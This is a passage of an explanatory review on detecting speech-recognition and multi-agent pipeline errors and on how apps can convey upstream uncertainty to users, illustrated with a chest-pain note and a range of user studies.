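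To train the detectors, the researchers ran the recogniser on clean recordings and distorted copies. They used words that changed in the distorted copy as examples of poor hearing, words that disappeared as examples of deletion, and words that were wrong even in the clean recording as examples of unfamiliar speech.

GPT-5.2 then used the detectors' results to ask for a repetition, a quieter room, an explanation or a spelling. If a word seemed both unclear and unfamiliar, the system treated it as unfamiliar, since repeating it was unlikely to help. The system could ask up to three times.

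Peng and colleagues compared the detectors with an entropy-based confidence score, set to give nearly the same rate of false alarms. The table shows the share of wrong words that each found:

| Recordings | Entropy score | Detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Finance calls, distorted | 41.57% | 52.26% |
| Finance calls, clean | 23.66% | 57.96% |
| Accented speech, clean | 13.26% | 39.38% |

The largest gains were on clean recordings, where the recogniser often made errors with high confidence. But the detectors had been trained on the same kinds of recording. On four sets unlike their training data, they did better than the entropy score on three and clearly worse on one, where they detected 43.63% of errors, compared with 75.00% for the entropy score.

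After three rounds of questions, the word error rate on noisy finance calls fell from 17.57% to 12.12%, a relative reduction of 31%. On Indian-accented English, it fell from 6.08% to 4.72%. Questions helped little on clean read speech, where they did no better than giving GPT-5.2 four alternative transcripts and asking it to correct the text. With noise or accents, questions worked much better than this correction method because the replies provided new audio.

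GPT-5.2 stood in for real users, and a synthetic voice read its replies clearly. When the replies were given the original speaker's accent, about a third of the gain on accented speech disappeared. The system correctly diagnosed only 69.4% of the errors caused by noise, but utterances with the wrong diagnosis still improved about 60% as much as those with the right one. Much of the benefit may therefore come from asking about the right words, whatever the question.

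In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) present PARDON, a system that looks only for errors that clearer sound would fix. They trained it on conversations recorded by both a distant microphone and one close to the speaker. If the recogniser transcribed the two recordings differently, asking the speaker to repeat the words would probably have helped. Hearing a name again can't show whether it is spelled "Ann" or "Anne", so the system learns not to ask for a repetition there.

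PARDON also estimates how many words the recogniser has missed, using the stretches of sound that the recogniser passed over. The expected number of errors at each point is

m = e × [(1 − d) + d × ℓ],

where e is the probability of a fixable error, d is the probability that such an error is a deletion, and ℓ is the likely number of deleted words. If e is 0.5, d is 0.4 and ℓ is 3, then m is 0.9. The system groups neighbouring words with high values and asks, for example, what the speaker said between "coming" and "at three". A language model can then change only that part of the transcript.

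Asking in this way reduced the word error rate by up to 24%. When Parashar and colleagues set each detector so that 70% of its alarms were right, PARDON found 10% to 49% of the errors in four collections of meetings and dinner conversations, and Peng and colleagues' method found 2% to 11%. The test counted only errors that the close microphone avoided, the kind PARDON was trained to find. This put Peng and colleagues' method at a disadvantage, because it also looks for unfamiliar words.

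A system also has to decide whether to ask the user about a doubtful word. In *Significant ASR Error Detection for Conversational Voice Assistants*, Harvill, Khaziev and colleagues give an example in which a recogniser wrote "turn all kitchen lights off" as "turn off kitchen lights off". The assistant could still do what the user wanted. Their method for recognising such harmless errors needs a correct transcript, so it can help developers choose what to improve, but an assistant can't use it to decide whether to interrupt a live conversation.

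### Estimating the risk of the final answer

As with accuracies, multiplying the components' confidence scores can give the wrong figure for the whole chain, even if each score is well calibrated. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two steps whose success depends on the same coin toss, so each succeeds half the time. The product is 0.25, but the true chance that both succeed is 0.5 if they both succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

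Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues proposed a different calculation in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026). They studied groups of four language models that pass answers to one another. Some earlier methods assume that a less reliable sender can only make the receiver's answer riskier, so they don't account for a receiver that corrects the sender's mistakes.

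Their method, IE-Prop, works with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that an answer is wrong. For a receiver with one sender, it calculates

log-odds of an error = b + (1 − r) × δ₀ + r × δ₁.

Here b reflects signs of doubt in the receiver, and r is the estimated risk that the sender was wrong. δ₀ is the effect of the exchange if the sender was right, and δ₁ is the effect if the sender was wrong. A small neural network estimates δ₀ and δ₁ from the text of the two messages. If the receiver seems to have rejected a wrong answer, δ₁ can be negative, which lowers the risk.

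Suppose the receiver alone would have a 20% risk of error, so b is about −1.39, and the exchange has δ₀ = −0.5 and δ₁ = 2. If the sender's risk is 30%, the calculation adds 0.25 to b and the receiver's risk rises to 24%. If the sender's risk is 80%, it adds 1.5 and the receiver's risk rises to 53%. The receiver's risk then becomes the sender's risk for the next model in the chain.

Ganguly and colleagues measured discrimination, which is how well the estimated risk separates wrong answers from right ones. IE-Prop improved it by about 0.05 on average over an established method. In chains where each model received only the previous one's output, carrying the risk forward raised discrimination from 0.631 to 0.655. Guessing would score 0.5, so many wrong answers would still get lower risk estimates than right ones. Discrimination also doesn't show whether answers with a stated risk of 24% are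 wrong about 24% of the time.

IE-Prop needs the receiver's message, so it can't warn the receiver before it replies, but an app could use the estimate to withhold the answer or rerun the chain. The test used only small Qwen3 models working on written questions. To use the method after a speech recogniser, a developer would have to train it on recordings with known transcripts. The method would also need a confidence score or other information from the recogniser, because a misheard "Tuesday" and a correct one can lead to identical transcripts and replies.

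## Telling a non-expert how far to trust an earlier stage

Even if each stage passes on the uncertainty from earlier stages, the app still has to present it in a form the user can understand and act on. Suppose an AI scribe records a patient saying how long they have had severe chest pain, and the speech recogniser gives "two days" a probability of 0.55 and "two hours" 0.45. The app could write "probably two days" or "two days (55%)" in the note, put a wavy red line under "days", or let the user play the recording.

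Little of the research on these options used errors from an earlier stage. Studies of words, ranges and probabilities mostly tested climate reports, official statistics and weather forecasts, while studies of hedges tested chatbots' answers to written questions. The main exceptions are experiments on highlighting doubtful words and slowing playback, which used real speech recognition errors.

### Words of probability and numerical ranges

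The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. In the 2009 study *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por asked volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities its authors had in mind. Many estimates fell outside the official ranges, even when the volunteers had the definitions in front of them.

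In 2014, Budescu, Por and colleagues reported a larger test in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. It used 25 samples of people from 24 countries, who read the statements in 17 languages. People took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that 27% of readers understood the words as intended, rising to 40% when the text also gave the numbers. Budescu told them that people may have mixed in their own views of how likely the events were.

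A doctor who reads "probably two days" may do the same. That can be sensible, because her knowledge of the patient is evidence that the recogniser didn't have. But she can't properly combine that evidence with the recogniser's output unless she knows how much doubt "probably" expresses.

Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC pair each probability word with a numerical range, which authors could narrow when the data allowed it. "Likely" might mean 60–85% by default, but an author could write "likely (65–75%)". When the choice is between two wordings, printing both is simpler.

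Ranges suit measurements better. To reflect the errors in the 2026 treadmill study, for example, a watch app could display a VO2 max of "34 to 58" instead of 40. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether showing uncertainty reduces trust, as developers may fear. They presented facts such as unemployment figures alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that the true figure could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly with the verbal statement. A range may preserve trust better because it shows how far off the figure could be, while the verbal statement leaves readers to guess.

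### Frequencies and stated probabilities

In the earlier invented example, the heart alarm was right 16% of the time. An app could express this as a frequency, such as "About 16 of 100 such alarms are right."

The best-known evidence for using frequencies comes from reasoning problems. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) asked students to work out how likely a positive test result was to be right, given how common the condition was and how often the test erred. Students used the correct reasoning in 16% of answers when the problems gave percentages and in 46% when they gave counts of people. A meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017) found lower figures, about 4% and 24%, but again a large gap.

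An app can do this calculation itself, so the user may gain less from the format than the students did. But a frequency like "16 of 100 such alarms" still makes clear what the number is a share of, which a percentage can leave unclear. When Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means, many thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area.

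Stated probabilities can improve decisions when the reader has a clear choice to make. In three experiments by Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), people played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided each night whether to pay to salt the roads. If salting costs $1,000 and an icy road brings a $6,000 penalty, salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of ice is above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. A manager who knows only the forecast temperature can't apply this rule.

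People who also received the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more. Advice on whether to salt didn't help by itself, but combining it with the probability worked best. The same reasoning applies to the chest pain. Although "two days" is the more likely wording, a 45% chance that the pain began two hours ago is much too high to ignore.

### Why a confidence score may not improve decisions

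Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people predict whether someone's income was above a certain level, with help from an AI model. Some participants also saw a score for the model's confidence in each prediction. These participants followed the model more when its confidence was high, so the scores adjusted their trust as intended. But their final predictions were no more accurate than those of participants who hadn't seen the scores.

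The researchers' explanation is that people need knowledge the model lacks. When the model was unsure about someone's income, the participants usually had no better information. As Palod and colleagues describe it, people couldn't tell right predictions from wrong ones with similar confidence scores. Suppose the model is right in 60% of its low-confidence cases and people working alone are right in 55% of them. People who respond to a low score by making their own predictions would then be less accurate, even if the score is perfectly calibrated.

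Doubt about an early component can be more useful than this, because the reader often has other evidence. The patient knows when the pain began, the doctor may remember the answer, and a person may make out a word that the recogniser got wrong. But a watch owner has no independent idea of their VO2 max, so a score would leave them in the same position as the people in the income experiment.

A bare score can also confuse people. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the number as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to.

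The researchers then showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots had a label, percentage or phrase that expressed high or low confidence, regardless of whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. This small difference suggests that showing low confidence may do little to stop people from believing a wrong answer. But the participants only looked at a screenshot and had no decision to make, so people with something at stake might pay more attention.

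### Hedges from a language model

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that did require decisions. In it, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw a fictional search engine's answers, half of which were correct. In two groups, half of the search engine's answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge. One group read first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other read general ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

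| Help given | Agreed with the AI | Own answers right | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 74.2% | |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and answer more accurately, but they also made people less willing to use it. General hedges had smaller effects on agreement and accuracy, and those effects could be due to chance. Even with hedges, people who had the AI did no better than people who had no AI and could search the web themselves.

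Because the hedges were random, they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They helped because they made people more cautious about a system that was wrong half the time. With a better system, the same caution could make people less accurate. A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. If those rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, hedging every answer would lower people's accuracy from 87.3% to 85.5%. With the general hedges, it would fall from 88.6% to 79.6%. Hedges therefore have to appear mainly on the doubtful answers, as in the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues that matched wording to the model's confidence.

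On their own, language models don't reliably tell readers how far to trust an earlier stage. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models used few hedges and used them inconsistently. In one of these studies, the models' stated confidence averaged 94%, whatever the quality of their explanations. It seems safer to have ordinary software fill in a fixed sentence with the recogniser's data than to ask a language model to choose how much doubt to express.

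### Marking the doubtful words

Kuhn and colleagues tested whether underlining a speech recogniser's low-confidence words, as a spellchecker underlines misspellings, helps people correct its transcripts. They asked 36 German speakers to correct three Whisper transcripts while listening to the recordings. Each person corrected one transcript without underlining, one with about 4% of the words underlined and one with 13–21% underlined. Their corrections reduced the word error rate by 47%, 48% and 45%, respectively, so underlining made no clear difference.

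With the lighter underlining, the odds that people changed an error were 2.6 times as high if it was underlined. Since they didn't correct more errors overall, the lines may have drawn their attention away from the other errors, or the recogniser may have given low scores to errors they would have noticed anyway. Participants couldn't replay the audio, so they had little chance to check an underlined word. An older test of voicemail transcripts by Burke, Amento and Isenhour (2006) found that highlighting made corrections slightly more accurate but no faster.

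In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2024) tested warnings for people who can't look at a screen. The 48 participants read phrases aloud, heard a synthetic voice read back the recogniser's transcript, and decided whether the transcript contained a mistake.

| Playback | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 80% | 4.5 seconds |
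| Always slow | 76% | 5.4 seconds |
| Slow only when the recogniser was unsure | 85% | 4.9 seconds |
| Beep when the recogniser was unsure | 79% | 5.4 seconds |

Slowing down only the doubtful transcripts worked significantly better than slowing down all of them, but its advantage over normal speed could be due to chance. Participants knew exactly what they had said, so they had the kind of independent evidence that was missing in the income experiment. Even so, across the four versions they found only 49% of the individual errors and 2% of the words the recogniser had added.

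Research on computer code suggests that the choice of which words to mark matters. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2025) gave 30 programmers AI-written code. Highlighting the parts that the model had given a low probability helped no more than highlighting nothing. The programmers worked faster and made more targeted edits when the highlights showed the parts that a programmer would probably need to change. A model can split its probability between two equally good variable names, just as a recogniser can split it between "um" and "uh". A scribe should therefore mark an uncertain "two days" but not an uncertain "um".

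Marks of uncertainty can even increase trust where it isn't deserved. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people difficult medical questions and gave them a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no sign of doubt. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on each doubtful word.

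People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI in 73.0% of cases, compared with 67.4% for those who saw no sign of doubt, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Scores for each step made people check less. They opened links for 31.8% of questions instead of 55.7%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these people treated the scores as a replacement for checking. None of the displays made answers more accurate, perhaps because the questions were hard and the model's scores were overconfident.

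### What a caveat about an earlier stage needs

*U-Lens* (2026), a design for long chatbot answers, treats doubt as something a reader has to locate, evaluate and respond to. To help with all of this, a caveat about an earlier component should contain four things:

- **The stage:** where the doubt comes from, such as an unclear recording or a blurred scan.
- **The claim:** which statement it affects, with the alternatives if the system has them.
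- **The consequence:** what could change if the statement is wrong.
- **The check:** the quickest way to find out.

Telling readers which stage is uncertain affects what they do next. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues in 2024, 20.7% of people who read "I'm not sure" blamed a limitation of the AI, compared with 7.4% of those who read "It's not clear". The second group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. If the doctor thinks the patient was vague about how long the pain lasted, she may record the duration as unknown, whereas she can ask again if she knows the recording was unclear.

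The chest pain note could express the doubt in four ways:

| Version | Text in the note |
|---|---|
| Bare sentence | Severe chest pain for two days. |
| Blanket disclaimer | Severe chest pain for two days. AI wrote this note, and it may contain mistakes. |
| Score | Severe chest pain for two days (confidence 55%). |
| Specific caveat | Severe chest pain for two days or two hours: the recording is unclear. Two hours could make this more urgent. Ask the patient now, or play the clip (3 seconds). |

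The bare sentence gives the doctor no reason to check. She may notice the mistake if she remembers the conversation, but a colleague who reads the note later can't.

The disclaimer applies equally to every sentence of every note, so it doesn't help her decide where to look. It may still be useful, since Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues (2024) in which statements about a language model's limitations reduced excessive trust. But general suspicion also lowers trust in the sentences that are correct.

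The score draws the doctor's attention to the right sentence, but she can't tell from it whether the doubt is about the severity, place or duration of the pain. She also can't tell that the alternative is "two hours", so she might assume the pain had lasted two or three days and see no need to act.

The specific caveat gives the doctor both possibilities and a way to choose between them. It also makes checking faster. Suppose one note in 50 contains a serious transcription error and each consultation lasts ten minutes. If she responded to the blanket disclaimer by replaying every recording, she would listen to 500 minutes of audio for each serious error. If 45% of specific caveats point to a real error and each check takes ten seconds, she would spend about 22 seconds for each error found.

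That comparison favours the caveat, because replaying the whole recording could also reveal missing words and errors the recogniser made with high confidence. The scribe can offer "two hours" only if the recogniser supplied that alternative and the position of the words in the recording.

The same four parts work for other components. A system that reads scanned documents could write, "The scan is blurred here, so the price of an emergency visit could be £180 or £130. Check the picture before you agree to a price." A watch could display, "The pulse sensor raised an alarm for an irregular heart rhythm, which can increase the risk of stroke. About 16 of 100 such alarms are correct. A heart trace at a clinic can show whether this one is."

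### Links to the evidence

Evidence links are most useful when the reader can interpret what they lead to. Most people can understand three seconds of recorded speech or read a price in a photograph, but few can judge the raw pulse signal behind a watch's alarm. A link to that signal would mainly make the alarm look well supported. A second measurement with a different device is a better check for the watch's owner.

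A link can reveal a transcription error only if it goes to the recording rather than the transcript, and the system should select the exact few seconds. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, people liked links that were attached to particular claims and showed the relevant extract, but said they might not open a source when in a hurry. In Kim and colleagues' later experiment with a fictional AI called Theta, most participants never opened a link. Those links led to whole web pages, so people might open a three-second clip more often.

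Links can also mislead. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust in an answer even when they give it little support. Audio can mislead too, because people tend to hear what they expect. Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011) played listeners an unclear phrase from a recorded emergency call, and many began to hear the words that the researchers suggested. A doctor who reads "two days" before playing a muffled clip may hear "two days" too. Showing both wordings, or playing the clip before showing either, should reduce this risk.

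### Asking the user

A scribe that detects the doubt during the consultation could ask, "Did you say two hours or two days?" The patient's answer would add new evidence, which rewording the note cannot do. Such questions reduced transcription errors in the spoken-dialogue system described earlier, although GPT-5.2 stood in for the users.

An assistant's questions may also make people less careful afterwards. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday choices such as buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three answers each person received broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the limit was one week.

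| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the assistant used people's replies to match the details of its answers to their preferences. Without the questions, it chose those details at random, which gave people more to object to. But this can't explain why people who had answered questions were more likely to accept a faulty answer when the fault was in a part of the plan that a question had covered (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%).

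These questions were about preferences rather than misheard words, so it is unclear whether the effect would carry over. If it does, a patient who has just confirmed "two hours" might read the note's description of the pain, including its location, less carefully. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that an app should ask people to check the finished text even after they have answered its questions.

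### How much evidence comes from earlier stages

| Method | What the experiments used | People tested on upstream errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Words, ranges, frequencies and probabilities | Climate reports, statistics, test problems and weather forecasts | No |
| Scores and hedges | AI predictions and answers to written questions | No |
| Underlined words | Speech recognition transcripts | Yes, with little or no benefit |
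| Slower playback | Dictated phrases | Yes, with a possible benefit |
| Links | Web pages | No |
| Questions about unclear words | Speech recognition errors | No, a language model gave the answers |
| Four-part caveat | None of these experiments tested it | No |

The case for the four-part caveat is therefore an extrapolation. The forecast experiments support combining a probability with advice, and the income experiment suggests that doubt is useful only to readers who have other evidence or can get it. Researchers could test the caveat directly by giving clinicians the four versions of the chest pain note, with access to the recording, and measuring how many errors they correct and how long they take.

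### What warnings cost

People learn to ignore warnings when there are too many. Suppose a recogniser gets 6% of the words wrong in a 1,500-word consultation, or 90 words. If its scores flag half of these errors, and half of all its warnings are false alarms, the doctor receives 90 warnings. Of the 16 people who left comments in the underlining experiment, ten found the underlining irritating and seven had begun to ignore it. A scribe would do better to limit its warnings to details that could change treatment, such as drug names, doses, durations and negations, even though this would leave some errors unmarked.

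Warnings can also reduce trust in correct text, as the medical hedges did. Leaving them out can reduce trust too, since people in the screenshot experiment lost more trust in the chatbot when a wrong answer had come with high confidence. A company may still be tempted to leave doubts out, because it notices at once when hedges make people less willing to use its product, while the damage from a confident error may reach it much later or never.

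An app could refuse to save the chest pain note until the doctor had chosen "hours" or "days". Designs that force people to think before they accept an AI's suggestion can reduce over-reliance, according to research that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* and Zheng and colleagues cite, but they take more effort and people like them less. The extra effort may be worthwhile for one detail that affects urgent care, but not for every doubtful word.

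Finally, a hedge can move responsibility from the company to the user. A few participants in the 2024 medical experiment suspected this, and one thought the AI expressed uncertainty "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". The suspicion is fair when the user has no practical way to check. A patient told to "please verify all information" has to find any mistakes in a note about a conversation they may barely remember, perhaps after the clinic has deleted the recording. If nobody can resolve the doubt, the system should leave the duration blank and say why, so that the next clinician knows to ask.
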